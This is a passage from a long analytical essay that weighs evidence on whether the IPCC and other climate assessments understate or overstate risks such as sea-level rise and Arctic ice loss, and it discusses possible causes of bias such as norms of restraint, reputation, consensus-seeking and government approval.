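Errors also cancelled out in several climate models from the 1970s. These models assumed that the atmosphere responds to extra carbon dioxide at once, ignoring the time the deep ocean takes to warm, which made them too sensitive. They also ignored all other greenhouse gases, which made the forcing too weak, so their temperature projections came out about right. Schmidt calls a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell the clearest example. Its cancelling errors hid a model that was too alarming, whereas those in the 1996 sea-level report hid an underestimate of ice loss.

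A supporter of the least-drama hypothesis could reply that temperature leaves less room for reticence because models calculate it directly, whereas scientists projecting sea level had to judge how to account for ice that their models could not simulate. That is a reasonable defence, but it narrows the claim from scientists understating climate change in general to them leaning towards mild statements when they have to fill a gap with judgement.

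### Arctic sea ice and other changes

Arctic sea ice remains the clearest case of a projection that was too mild. Brysse and colleagues report that the ice recovered somewhat after its record low in 2007 but stayed near or below its long-term downward trend, which was steeper than the models had projected. The ice reached another record low in 2012.

The 2012 record low still stood in 2025, so a comparison that stops in 2012 ends at the lowest point and makes the models look worse than one that includes the next decade. The ice was still far less extensive than when satellite measurements began, but it had not kept shrinking as fast as the summers of 2007 and 2012 seemed to suggest.

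The *Copenhagen Diagnosis* lists further changes that exceeded expectations, though they vary in how well they support the hypothesis. Rainfall had intensified in already rainy areas faster than scientists had predicted. The upper ocean had absorbed 50% more heat between 1963 and 2003 than earlier calculations indicated, but this corrected an estimate of the past, not a prediction. Carbon dioxide emissions were following the IPCC's highest scenarios until the financial crisis. Brysse and colleagues count this as fitting the pattern, while acknowledging the objection that nobody had meant the scenarios to be reliable over a few years. Emissions also depend on economies and governments, so an error in predicting them is weak evidence of how climate scientists treat alarming findings.

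Frozen ground in the Arctic holds an estimated 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere, and thawing could release some of it as greenhouse gases. According to the *Copenhagen Diagnosis*, none of the IPCC's projections up to then had included this. The omission could matter more in future, and it is a good reason to suspect that long-range projections were too low. But no resulting understatement has been observed, and the temperature projections have so far matched the measurements without it.

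### What hindsight cannot show

There are few independent tests, because successive IPCC reports use many of the same models and data, and the quantities they project depend on one another. Faster warming melts more ice and expands seawater more, so an error in projected temperature carries over to projected sea level, as it probably did in 1990. The 17 temperature projections are not all independent either, since three are scenarios from the same 1988 model.

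Most of the comparisons also cover short periods. Rahmstorf and his colleagues suspected that natural variation had pushed warming into the upper part of the IPCC's range. A few cooler years lowered the trend from 0.22 °C per decade to between 0.17 and 0.19 °C, in the middle of the range, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Updated graphs of Rahmstorf et al. (Science 2007)*. The first warming result therefore no longer supported a claim of understatement, but the sea-level gap remained in 2012.

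Acceleration is harder to measure than a trend. *Timescales for detecting a significant acceleration in sea level rise* reports that in records shorter than about 90 years, sea level rise seems to speed up or slow down depending on the starting year. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that the ice sheets' contribution to sea level rise accelerated from 1993 to 2023 but slowed from 2005 to 2023, at least partly because of natural year-to-year variation. A critic of the IPCC and a critic of alarmism could therefore each choose a period that supports their view.

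The measurements used to check projections can themselves be revised. For years, satellite data seemed to show that sea-level rise was steady or even slowing, although ice was melting faster. Scientific American's *Satellite Snafu Masked True Sea Level Rise for Decades* describes how scientists traced the contradiction to a badly calibrated sensor on the first satellite. Zheng and colleagues have since corrected for a suspected drift in a later instrument, which lowers the estimated acceleration again. A projection of faster rise would have looked too alarming until the first correction brought the measurements closer to it.

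The choice of cases may itself create an apparent pattern of understatement. People study Arctic sea ice and the ice sheets partly because they changed surprisingly fast, and researchers rarely write papers about projections that came out as expected unless someone has challenged them. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are a small share of climate scientists' projections, but defend them as the ones that matter most in public debate. Hausfather and colleagues avoided the problem by setting inclusion rules and counting every projection that qualified. Their sample shows no tendency towards understatement. Nobody seems to have done the same for ice, rainfall and other changes, where the known surprises are concentrated.

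Finally, hindsight is almost useless for judging how well a panel handles unlikely disasters. Suppose a panel puts the chance of each of 20 independent disasters at 1% when the true chance is 5%. It has understated every risk fivefold, but there is a 36% chance that none of them happens and its record looks perfect. If its figures had been right, that chance would have been 82%. Even 20 cases are therefore too few to reliably tell a good panel from a bad one, and for the collapse of an ice sheet there is only one. In its most recent complete assessment, the IPCC drew a separate dashed curve for sea-level rise under very high emissions. The curve includes rapid ice-sheet processes that the IPCC could not rule out but had low confidence in projecting. It runs to 2100, and thirty years of satellite data cannot show whether the IPCC drew it too low.

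## Do climate assessments say less than the research behind them?

Comparing a report with the research it summarises avoids the problems of hindsight, but the results conflict. Published sea-level studies mostly have higher upper estimates than the IPCC's reports, while the IPCC's summaries for policymakers seem to be slightly more alarming than the technical summaries behind them.

### Seventy-four sea-level studies

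*Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) collected 74 studies that project global sea level, nearly all to about 2100. It left out studies that covered only one or two causes of the rise. Because the projections start and end in different years, it converted each to a rate per century, so a rise of 55 cm over 110 years counts as 50 cm. Where a study gave percentiles, it used the 95th as the upper estimate.

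Central estimates of sea-level rise stayed fairly steady over the decades, but the upper estimates changed. In the 1980s the studies' upper estimates ran from 1.3 to 1.8 m. By 2007 they had fallen to between 0.6 and 0.9 m, and since 2013 they have ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 m. For high emissions, most of the upper estimates from individual studies exceed the IPCC's. Garner and colleagues conclude that the IPCC has tended to err on the side of least drama. One of them, Jonathan Overpeck, had criticised the 2007 sea-level decision.

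The IPCC's own ranges, as they list them, are hard to compare with one another:

| IPCC report | Range for the end of the century (m) | What the range covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.31–1.10 | Business-as-usual emissions, from low to high climate sensitivity; the lowest scenario starts at 0.16 |
| 1996 | 0.13–0.94 | The most extreme results across all scenarios |
| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 | All climate models and 35 emissions scenarios |
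| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 | 5th to 95th percentile of model results across six scenarios, without faster ice flow |
| 2013 | 0.26–0.82 | "Likely" range across four scenarios, roughly the 17th to 83rd percentile |

The top of the IPCC's projected range for sea-level rise went from 0.59 m in 2007 to 0.82 m in 2013. The 2007 range stops at the 95th percentile and the 2013 range at about the 83rd, so the IPCC had raised its projection by more than those two figures suggest.

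Garner and colleagues suggest several reasons why the IPCC's upper estimates are lower than other people's. The 2013 report relied most on physical models, which may understate the effect of warming ice sheets, and it gave a narrower range of percentiles than most studies do. Large groups that must agree may settle on conservative results. The IPCC's authors are also all scientists, whereas the few projections made with coastal planners all included a high-end estimate. Only the reason about large groups is the least-drama hypothesis itself, and the comparison cannot separate its effect from those of the others.

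The comparison also depends on when studies were published. The database contains no new projection of total sea-level rise published between the 2001 and 2007 reports, so in 2007 the IPCC had no recent published totals to understate. Twenty new studies appeared before the 2013 report. Some of the highest figures were not available for that report because they depend on a 2016 study by Robert DeConto and David Pollard, whose ice-sheet model showed much faster Antarctic ice loss. When Bakker and colleagues included that study's ice loss in their high-emissions projection in 2017, their central estimate rose from 1.16 to 1.95 m.

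### How much the percentile explains

The difference in percentiles can produce a large gap between upper estimates even when the underlying projections are the same. An invented projection of sea level rise might have a central estimate of 60 cm and a 17th to 83rd percentile range of 40 to 80 cm. If its uncertainty is roughly normal (a bell curve), the 83rd percentile lies 0.95 standard deviations above the centre, so one standard deviation is about 21 cm. The 95th percentile, 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, is then about 94 cm. If two teams shared this projection but one reported the 83rd percentile and the other the 95th, their upper estimates would be 80 and 94 cm, and the first team would look 14 cm more cautious.

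Two real projections of sea-level rise show much the same pattern. For high emissions, the IPCC's 2013 report gave a median of 0.74 m by 2100 and a likely range that ended at 0.98 m. A 2014 study by Robert Kopp and colleagues gave a median of 0.79 m and a 95th percentile of 1.21 m. The upper estimates are 23 cm apart, but if the upper half of the IPCC's range follows a bell curve, its 95th percentile would be about 1.15 m. That would reduce the gap to 6 cm, about the same as the gap between the medians.

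Six projections in the database, from five studies, can also be compared like for like with the IPCC's 2013 figure, because they give an 83rd or 84th percentile for a high-emissions scenario. Four are above the IPCC's figure and two are below. Two of the four higher ones extrapolate from the past relationship between temperature and sea level, a method in which the IPCC had low confidence. Without those two, the projections split evenly. So few cases cannot settle much, but they show a far weaker tendency to exceed the IPCC's figure than the full set of upper estimates does.

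The choice of percentile can still do harm. Someone building a sea wall or siting a nuclear power station needs to know about the top 17% of outcomes, and a likely range leaves them out. The IPCC may have believed everything the individual studies reported and still have told planners less than those studies did. Whether that counts as understatement depends on whether the complaint is about the IPCC's judgement or about what it chose to publish.

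Garner and colleagues cite a 2014 survey by Benjamin Horton, another of their co-authors, in which most of the experts expected more sea-level rise by 2100 than the IPCC's likely range. This favours the least-drama hypothesis more clearly than the database does, because a survey comes closer to testing scientists' judgement. But the respondents were not necessarily the people who wrote the report, so the result does not show that the IPCC's authors held anything back.

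### Do new findings come out worse than expected?

If assessments understate a threat, later research should keep correcting them upwards. The sociologist William Freudenburg and his co-author Violetta Muselli tried to measure whether it does. They expected understatement because industry-funded critics attack alarming findings and leave reassuring ones alone, so errors that understate the threat survive longer.

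Freudenburg and Muselli (2010), in *Global warming estimates, media expectations, and the asymmetry of scientific challenge*, sampled newspaper reports of studies rather than the studies themselves, because critics could have dismissed a selection of studies as biased. They searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* for 1998 to 2002 and for 2008. They used only January, February, July and August, because journalists had told them that editors favour climate stories in the coldest and hottest months. After removing editorials, letters and policy news, they had 137 articles about scientific findings.

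They then sorted each article by whether it described the new finding as worse than the scientific consensus of the time, about as expected, or better. They did this separately for climate change itself and for its consequences, but found no significant difference between the two:

| Period | Worse | As expected | Better | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 89 | 13 | 4 | 106 |
| 2008 | 28 | 2 | 1 | 31 |
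| **Both** | **117** | **15** | **5** | **137** |

Findings that climate change was worse than expected outnumbered findings that it was not as bad as expected by more than 20 to 1. Freudenburg and Muselli called this strong but initial support for their view and asked for tests using other methods.

The idea behind the test is sound. An unbiased estimate should already include everything its authors know, so they should not be able to predict which way the next revision will go. Suppose a panel projects 60 cm, but thinks there is a three-in-four chance that its next report will project 70 cm and a one-in-four chance that it will project 50 cm. The average of those is 65 cm, and the panel should publish 65 cm now. In symbols, where E means the average over everything the panel thinks it might learn:

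today's estimate = E(next estimate)

The rule concerns the average size of revisions, so counting their directions is not quite enough to test it. An unbiased estimate could rise by 1 cm nine times out of ten and fall by 9 cm the tenth time. Freudenburg and Muselli counted directions but did not measure sizes. For sea level, though, the uncertainty extends further upwards than downwards, so an unbiased panel should make frequent small cuts and occasional large increases. This makes a long run of upward revisions harder to explain without bias.

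A bigger problem is that newspapers do not report a fair sample of findings. If better and worse findings were equally common, newspapers would have had to pick the worse ones about 23 times as readily to produce this ratio. Editors need not have so strong a preference themselves, because journals and university press offices select findings before they do. If each of the three favoured worse findings by a factor of three, the combined factor would be 27.

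Freudenburg and Muselli answered this by citing an earlier study, which found that these four newspapers exaggerated doubts about climate change. If anything, then, the newspapers should have reported too many reassuring findings. But the two researchers also explain that newspapers covered climate policy and climate science as different kinds of story, often with different reporters, and that the science stories quoted other scientists instead of political critics. A slant in the policy coverage is therefore weak evidence of which studies the science reporters chose.

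The 137 articles are also not independent tests, because one surprise about an ice sheet can lead to years of stories that all point the same way. The IPCC's own revisions are a slower test but less affected by what makes the news, and they have not always been upward. The top of its sea-level range fell in 1996, 2001 and 2007, partly because of changes in method, before rising in 2013. Garner and colleagues suggest that the research may have gone through "negative learning", in which new technical information temporarily leads scientists away from the right answer.

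### Words for confidence

IPCC authors use standard terms to show how certain their findings are. "Confidence" runs from very low to very high and reflects the evidence and how far experts agree. "Likelihood" terms stand for probabilities, and "likely" means at least 66%. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counted 3,191 of these terms in the 2013 report on physical science. The average confidence was medium and the average likelihood was "likely", or "unlikely" for a negative statement. In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower. The paper called this tone "remarkably conservative", given how strongly scientists agree that people are changing the climate.

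But medium confidence is an understatement only if the evidence justified higher confidence. Scientists can agree that people are warming the planet and still be unsure about rainfall in a particular region or the number of future cyclones, and Herrando-Pérez and colleagues themselves warn against confusing the two. Their count also omits many of the IPCC's surest statements, because the guidelines let authors state an overwhelming finding as plain fact, with no confidence term. For example, "human influence on the climate system is clear" is not counted. The same guidelines encourage authors to discuss unlikely but severe outcomes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, and the expressions of low probability in those warnings can make a report look more conservative on this measure.

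The count is more useful for comparing parts of the report. On a scale where 3 is medium confidence or "likely", the averages were between 3.1 and 3.5 in the main chapters, their executive summaries, the Technical Summary and the Summary for Policymakers. In 2013, at least, neither the scientists nor the governments noticeably changed how certain the wording was overall when they shortened the report. Individual statements could still have changed without moving the average, and the averages don't show which findings were left out.

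### Summaries that lean towards the severe end

A newer study, *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* by Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, looked at what the summaries emphasise. It used large language models to compare about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from the IPCC's six assessments and ten American and British news outlets. One set of pairs compared the Summary for Policymakers with the Technical Summary, a longer document that condenses the chapters, and the other compared news coverage with the Summary for Policymakers.

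According to Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, three language models from different companies compared each claim with its source and rated the pair from −2 to +2. A positive score meant that the claim stressed the more severe end of the source's range. In all six assessments, the Summary for Policymakers was more severe than the Technical Summary, by 4% to 13% of the maximum possible shift. The shift was larger in the last three assessments than in the first three, and it peaked in 2007. Newspapers added another 5% to 9%.

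These shifts are consistent in direction but small, averaging 0.08 to 0.26 points on a scale that ends at +2. The largest average would result if about a quarter of the claims moved up by one point and the rest did not change. According to the abstract of *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, the summaries stay within the IPCC's accepted scientific ranges. Their writers mostly put more emphasis on the higher values in those ranges. That may suit readers who have to prepare for bad outcomes, but a reader who takes the emphasised number as the most likely one will be too alarmed.

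Pielke calls the findings preliminary because the paper is a preprint and its data were not yet available when he wrote. He wants others to repeat the work with different methods. The three models' scores pointed in the same direction, though Gemini's were lower. This makes it somewhat less likely that the result comes from a quirk of one model, but models trained on similar text may share the same biases.

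Pielke thinks the study by Galiani and colleagues "comprehensively refutes" the idea that climate scientists purposely play down their findings, which he attributes to Brysse and colleagues and Hansen. But Brysse and colleagues described a habit that comes from professional values and need not be deliberate. They were also concerned with how scientists judge the evidence, which happens before anyone writes a summary. Pielke himself points out that Galiani and colleagues measured only two steps of a seven-stage process that runs from choosing emissions scenarios to newspaper coverage. They did not compare the chapters with the literature.

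The study is a better argument against the broader claim that the need for consensus always makes a text milder. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) describes how governments have to agree on every sentence of the summary. Yet if the preprint is right, the summary is slightly more severe than the document it condenses.

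Governments may still have softened the summary. LSE's *The Daily Mail is still promoting climate change denial*, a commentary on the IPCC's 2023 synthesis report, says some government representatives had the authors' statements removed or altered, and that one can argue the summary is conservative as a result. Scientists could write a draft that stresses severe outcomes, and delegates could then partly weaken that emphasis. Galiani and colleagues compared only finished documents, so their scores reflect the combined effect.

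### The glacier error and the highest scenario

The chapters have overstated threats too. The best-known case is the 2007 assessment's statement that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to melt completely by 2035. The intended date was three centuries away, according to Herrando-Pérez and colleagues. "Very likely" stands for a probability of at least 90%, so the statement attached strong assurance to the wrong date.

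A slip like this does not show a general bias towards alarm. It counts somewhat against the least-drama hypothesis, since it passed review despite probably being one of the most alarming claims in the report. But one sentence among thousands is weak evidence of how reviewers usually behave.

The dispute about emissions scenarios matters more, because it concerns a large part of the research. The highest scenario in common use, RCP8.5, and its successor, SSP5-8.5, assume emissions large enough to produce a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. Pielke argues that modellers included such a scenario because it was useful to them, not because it was plausible, and that others then presented it as business as usual. He accepts that researchers often had good scientific reasons to use it. According to Public, a newsletter hostile to the IPCC, the two scenarios account for nearly 60% of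 the references (presumably references to scenarios) in the IPCC's special report on the ocean and frozen regions.

In April 2026 ScenarioMIP, the group that designs scenarios for the next round of climate modelling, published a paper that concluded, as quoted by Public, that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". Public takes this to mean that the scenario describes a world that cannot exist. The word "become" allows a milder reading, that the scenario was once a reasonable high-end case but events have since ruled it out. Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, objects in *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision* to treating the change as proof that climate science failed.

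The argument was still going on in December 2026. President Trump claimed that a United Nations climate group, the IPCC, had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. Yandell (2026), in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’*, found that it had not, and that Trump was probably distorting updated climate scenarios that other scientists had proposed. Media Matters also describes the update as the IPCC's decision, contradicting Yandell's account.

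A projection based on an implausible scenario can still be correct. "If emissions rise this much, the sea will rise by about 74 cm" can be true even if emissions never rise that much. An author or reader who drops the "if" overstates the expected rise, sometimes by a lot. In the 2013 report, the central estimate for 2100 was 74 cm under RCP8.5 and 53 cm under the medium scenario RCP4.5. This 21 cm difference is larger than the 14 cm difference that came from the choice of percentile in the invented example.

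Assuming emissions that are too high can offset using a percentile that is too low for the purpose. A planner who built for the top of the IPCC's likely range under RCP8.5 would have allowed for 98 cm of sea-level rise. The 2014 study by Kopp and colleagues put the 95th percentile under RCP4.5 at 93 cm, so the planner would have ended up with roughly the protection that a more careful choice of both scenario and percentile would have given.

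Heavy use of RCP8.5 also affects how to interpret the other studies. Garner and colleagues compared high-emissions projections with IPCC ranges whose upper ends also came from high emissions, so a bias towards high scenarios would raise both sides of the comparison. Such a bias matters more for the newspaper study, where a finding can look worse than expected merely because the researchers assumed higher emissions. Galiani and colleagues found that selective use of scenarios contributed least to the shift in the summaries. Pielke replies that a writer who stresses the top of a range covering several scenarios is stressing the highest scenario anyway.

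### Can both be true?

An assessment's summary can overstate the chapter it is based on and still understate the research. Suppose published studies allow for a sea-level rise of up to 120 cm. The chapter authors report a central estimate of 60 cm and a range of 40 to 80 cm, and the summary writers tell governments that the sea could rise "by as much as 80 cm". The summary is more dramatic than the chapter because it omits the central estimate, but its figure is still 40 cm below the highest published one. Summary writers who stay within the chapter's range cannot include the higher figures that the chapter left out.

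Something like this may have happened with the IPCC's 2007 assessment. Galiani and colleagues found the largest shift towards severity in that assessment, but its main sea-level range left out accelerating ice loss. Their method compares one IPCC document with another, so when both give a range that stops at 59 cm, a summary that stresses the 59 cm counts as a shift towards severity.

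## Why would a panel lean towards the milder statement?

Authors who leave the highest published values out of a chapter may have sound scientific reasons, or they may be responding to pressures they hardly notice. Researchers have proposed six such pressures: norms of restraint, fear for reputation, attacks from outside science, the wish to present a consensus, the need for government approval, and attachment to earlier estimates. There is little evidence for some of them, and not all would push estimates in the same direction.

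### Norms of restraint

Brysse and colleagues used the debate over the dinosaurs' extinction to show that scientists resist dramatic conclusions even when nobody outside science cares about the answer. In the 1980s and 1990s, scientists argued over whether a giant meteorite had killed the dinosaurs almost at once. No industry stood to lose money, yet many geologists and palaeontologists resisted the idea. Anthony Hallam, an outspoken opponent, wrote in 1981 that it was "intuitively more satisfying" to look for causes among familiar phenomena. The palaeontologist Dale Russell observed that a colleague would probably favour the hypothesis that fitted the data and satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

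Geologists had a particular reason to feel this way, because in the 19th century they came to associate sudden catastrophes with miracles and the clergy, and gradual change with proper science. Brysse and colleagues accept that physicists and chemists do not share this history, so they argue more broadly that scientists who value objectivity and dispassion distrust any conclusion that stirs emotion. The dinosaur debate cannot test that claim, since the geologists' history alone may explain their resistance.

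The debate also doesn't show whether scientists resisted the theory because it was dramatic or because it was new. Hallam complained that independent evidence for events in outer space was much harder to find, which is a reasonable objection to a new theory, frightening or not. Relativity also met resistance, as Brysse and colleagues note, although it wasn't frightening.

Panels do not always choose the milder statement. In its 2007 report, two years after Hurricane Katrina and amid a fierce dispute among specialists, the IPCC judged it "likely" that intense tropical cyclones had become more active in some regions since 1970, and more likely than not that humans had contributed. Ten experts with a wide range of opinions later reached a slightly weaker judgement, as they were unsure whether past changes had exceeded natural variation.

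### Fear for reputation

A false alarm can expose scientists to public attack, as happened to NASA when the Arctic ozone hole it warned of in 1992 did not appear. A *Washington Times* editorial accused the agency of crying wolf and of wanting to create panic for ideological reasons. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter called the episode another blow to NASA's credibility. Scientists were critical too, and Melvyn Shapiro of the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency implied that the work was "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman then said there would be no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell".

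This is good evidence that NASA became more careful about publicity, but weaker evidence about assessments, because a scientist can avoid press releases and still report the full range of possibilities to a panel. Brysse and colleagues say they know of no comparable case in which environmentalists or the political left attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. Scientists do criticise one another for understatement, as they did over the 2007 sea-level range, but those critics did not accuse its authors of manipulating the public.

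Two ozone researchers told Brysse's team that IPCC reports had been too mild, but they meant different things. Shanklin thought that authors published milder best guesses than the ones they held, to protect their credibility. Neil Harris, who had contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each report had underemphasised "the more extreme possibilities". Harris's complaint doesn't imply that authors misreported their beliefs, because a panel could report its best guess honestly and still say too little about the worst case.

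Fear for their reputations can also discourage scientists from doing research that a panel would later summarise. The philosopher Huw Price, who helped found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, calls a subject a "reputation trap" if it is so disreputable that anyone who takes it seriously becomes disreputable too. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), Price worries that grave but unlikely risks may fall into such traps. His example, however, is a possible benefit: cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur at around room temperature. The claim became famous in 1989, but many laboratories could not reproduce it, and most physicists have since ignored new reports of success.

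The best evidence in Price's account is the response to a 2019 study in *Nature*, in which a team funded by Google found no sign of cold fusion. Yet the chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory said the paper had given his group the impetus to start work in a field that others had considered "a career ender". Negative results don't usually attract people to a subject, so the respectability of Google and *Nature* probably made the difference. The team also gave the group a scientific reason to start, by arguing that nobody had yet created the conditions in which the effect might occur.

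Cold fusion is a poor example of stigma suppressing a truth. Price bet several critics that at least one of two inventors would produce fairly convincing evidence of excess heat within three years. A panel of three physicists ruled against him. He remains optimistic about the field but concedes that far more fringe ideas have failed than have triumphed. Stigma saves scientists from wasting time on most of those ideas, but it might also keep them from studying a real danger.

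### Physicists who judged their own experiment

Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in 2000, people asked whether it might create a particle of "strange matter" that could slowly convert the whole Earth into more of the same. The laboratory commissioned a safety report. According to Johnson's *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the chance of making a dangerous particle was at most 1 in 10,000 in one of the report's models, and the report described this as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". A second version lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000. Both figures were upper limits, so the true risk could have been far lower. Still, Johnson points out that US regulators frequently act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person.

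Adrian Kent objected, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, that theoretical physicists and administrators had chosen the standard of safety without involving risk professionals or representatives of the public. The people best able to judge the danger were also the people who wanted the experiment. The same problem arose with the black holes that critics feared from the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Every potential expert witness had a personal stake, as Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, puts it, such as the wish to keep a career in science. (The other stake he mentions is the fear of falling into one.)

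Physicists' reasons for saying that colliders would not create dangerous black holes changed over time, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2003 a group at CERN, which runs the Geneva collider, argued instead that any such black holes would quickly evaporate. A later paper used astrophysics to argue that, in some scenarios, they would grow too slowly to matter. The physicists may have begun with the conclusion, or they may have been right that colliders were safe and simply repaired a weak argument. In *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), the physicist Joseph Kapusta called for better communication to calm fears he considered unreasonable, so that people could concentrate on truly serious threats.

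Ordinary research habits may be enough to explain the physicists' attitude, even if none of them feared for their careers. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* points out that researchers often drop a hypothesis with at best a 1% chance of being correct. They lose little by doing so when the worst outcome is a missed discovery. When the hypothesis is that an experiment will destroy the planet, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high. A physicist who applied the everyday standard here would understate the danger.

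### Attacks from outside

Harris gave Brysse an example of how the kind of attacks Freudenburg and Muselli describe can affect scientists. Industry "absolutely vilified" Ben Santer, the lead author of the chapter in which the IPCC first definitively attributed global warming to human activity. Harris thought this had made the scientists who wrote later assessments much more cautious.

*Seepage*, a 2015 paper by Stephan Lewandowsky, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, examines whether critics influence climate scientists in a subtler way. For years, critics had claimed that global warming had "paused". Climate scientists rejected the claim, but many wrote papers about the "pause" or "hiatus". *Seepage* suggests three psychological reasons for this. Scientists whom critics call alarmists may hold back to avoid fitting the stereotype. A loud minority can make an opinion seem more common than it is.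 And people tend to think that propaganda influences others but not themselves, so they do not guard against it.

However, scientists can borrow vocabulary without lowering their estimates. Surface warming did vary from decade to decade, and scientists had good reason to study a period of slow warming regardless of what critics said. The paper describes a way that outside pressure could reach a panel, but showing how much it does would require comparing estimates made with and without such pressure.

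Brysse and colleagues doubt that outside attacks are the main cause. IPCC authors come from all over the world, so American politics cannot explain a general pattern, and some scientists respond to pressure by defying it. Brysse and colleagues think attacks matter because they push in the same direction as scientists' own values. This also makes the two causes hard to tell apart, since either could produce a mild report.

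### The wish to speak with one voice

For their 2019 book *Discerning Experts*, Oreskes, Oppenheimer and colleagues studied the inner workings of panels that assessed acid rain, ozone depletion and the West Antarctic ice sheet. They found that scientists feared officials might mistake open disagreement for ignorance, or use it as an excuse to do nothing. Panels therefore looked for conclusions that every member could accept. They were also reluctant to give any estimate when the data conflicted.

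The 2007 report's treatment of ice flow fits this description, although no one interviewed about that decision mentioned pressure to agree. Brysse and colleagues call a refusal to estimate perhaps "the ultimate version of under-prediction". But leaving an item out understates the threat only if including it would have made the total worse and readers treat the omission as zero. A panel that leaves out an uncertain cooling effect will overstate warming in the same way.

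A panel can also agree on a wide range, as the 2007 authors did for climate sensitivity. *Discerning Experts* adds detail from more assessments, but it is not independent confirmation of the least-drama paper, because the two share several authors and some cases.

### Government approval

Governments try to change the IPCC's summaries before they approve them. In the review of the latest assessment's summary on cutting emissions, China proposed replacing "the phase-out of fossil fuels" with narrower wording about coal and subsidies. India and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete the phrase. The approved summary uses "phase-out" once, about facilities with high emissions. Governments clearly weakened the text here, but the disputed sentence was about the remedy rather than the size of the threat.

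In *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (2025), Zuhad Hai, a political scientist at New York University, looked for the pattern behind such requests. He took 574 statements from six summaries in the last two complete assessments and used published accounts of the negotiations to record which of 86 countries had asked for changes and which had opposed them. The main division was among large polluters, with older industrial powers such as the United States and Britain on one side and newer ones such as China and India on the other. Hai had expected an important division between large polluters and the countries most exposed to climate change. The two groups of polluters argued more about whom the science should single out than about how strong it should sound. A country's position on the US-led world order, estimated from its votes at the United Nations, explained 48% of the variation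 in its position at the IPCC, compared with 13% for its emissions.

Large polluters disagreed less over findings that were still uncertain. Hai suggests that uncertainty lets them weaken a statement together. He calls this result only suggestive, and the effect is small. The United States and Saudi Arabia agreed on 14 statements and disagreed on 22, and the largest effect he estimates would mean about two fewer disagreements between them. He did not measure whether the final text became milder.

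His data do show one reason approval might favour mild wording. Small countries lack the staff to intervene often, and many are among the most vulnerable to climate change, so the governments with the most reason to ask for stronger statements may speak least. However, the warnings about ice loss became stronger in the last months before approval in 2007, and the summaries seem slightly more severe overall than the technical documents they summarise.

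### Anchoring

People who have a number in mind tend to stay close to it, even when they have reason to change it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this habit, known as anchoring, in 1974. Brysse and colleagues think it affects estimates of climate sensitivity, which scientists have long put at about 3 °C. In 2005 an experiment that ran simplified climate models many times gave a probability of nearly 5% that the true sensitivity was above 8 °C. The IPCC's 2007 report did little to explore what such a high value would mean.

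The panel may have neglected the result because it was so far from the familiar number. It may also have doubted that simplified models were much use for estimating extreme values. Hansen's later figure was close to the familiar one, but a good central estimate does not show that the panel was right to say so little about the high end.

### Which causes push in one direction?

The least-drama hypothesis needs causes that push estimates down more often than up. Several of the proposed causes do this only in certain conditions:

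| Cause | Direction of the expected error |
|---|---|
| Norms of restraint | Mild if scientists distrust drama; towards existing beliefs if they distrust novelty |
| Fear for reputation | Mild, where false alarms bring faster or harsher blame than missed threats |
| Outside attack | Mild, where critics attack only alarming findings |
| Speaking with one voice | Towards the middle, and mild when the doubt is mostly about how bad things could get |
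| Government approval | Either way, depending on which governments speak up |
| Anchoring | Towards the earlier value, which may be too low or too high |

A panel can arrive at a milder statement because its members want to agree, even if none of them dislikes drama. In an invented example, three authors expect the sea to rise by 30 to 70 cm, 40 to 90 cm and 50 to 160 cm. The only values all three accept are 50 to 70 cm. If the panel publishes that range, it drops 20 cm from the bottom of their combined range and 90 cm from the top.

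This may help explain why the IPCC has erred towards the milder statement on sea level but not on temperature. Uncertainty about ice loss extends much further upwards than downwards, so a panel that leaves out both extremes leaves out more of the high end. A general distaste for alarming results should have lowered the temperature projections too, unless it only affects results that depend on scientists' judgement. The record so far fits both explanations.

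### Explanations that need no bias

Ignorance was enough to explain the Arctic sea-ice error of 2007. A process that speeds up can also make honest forecasts too low again and again. Brysse and colleagues mention this possibility for the climate as a whole. Suppose a glacier adds 1 mm a year to the sea and the rate grows by 0.1 mm a year every year. A forecaster who assumes that the present rate will continue expects 30 mm over 30 years. The true figure is 75 mm, because the forecast leaves out

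shortfall = ½ × (yearly growth in the rate) × (years)² = ½ × 0.1 × 30² = 45 mm

If the forecaster measures the new rate 30 years later and makes the same assumption, the next forecast will also be 45 mm short. From outside, this looks like a preference for mild answers. But the innocent explanation becomes less convincing each time, because a forecaster who keeps erring in the same direction should start to correct for it.

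Publication deadlines lowered the 2007 sea-level range, but they can also make estimates too high. Projections of future warming fell between the IPCC's first two reports, so a strict deadline then would have led the panel to overstate the warming.

Very small probabilities carry another risk of understatement, which *Probing the Improbable* (2008) describes using the colliders. A safety argument gives the chance of disaster on the assumption that the argument is correct. The full chance is

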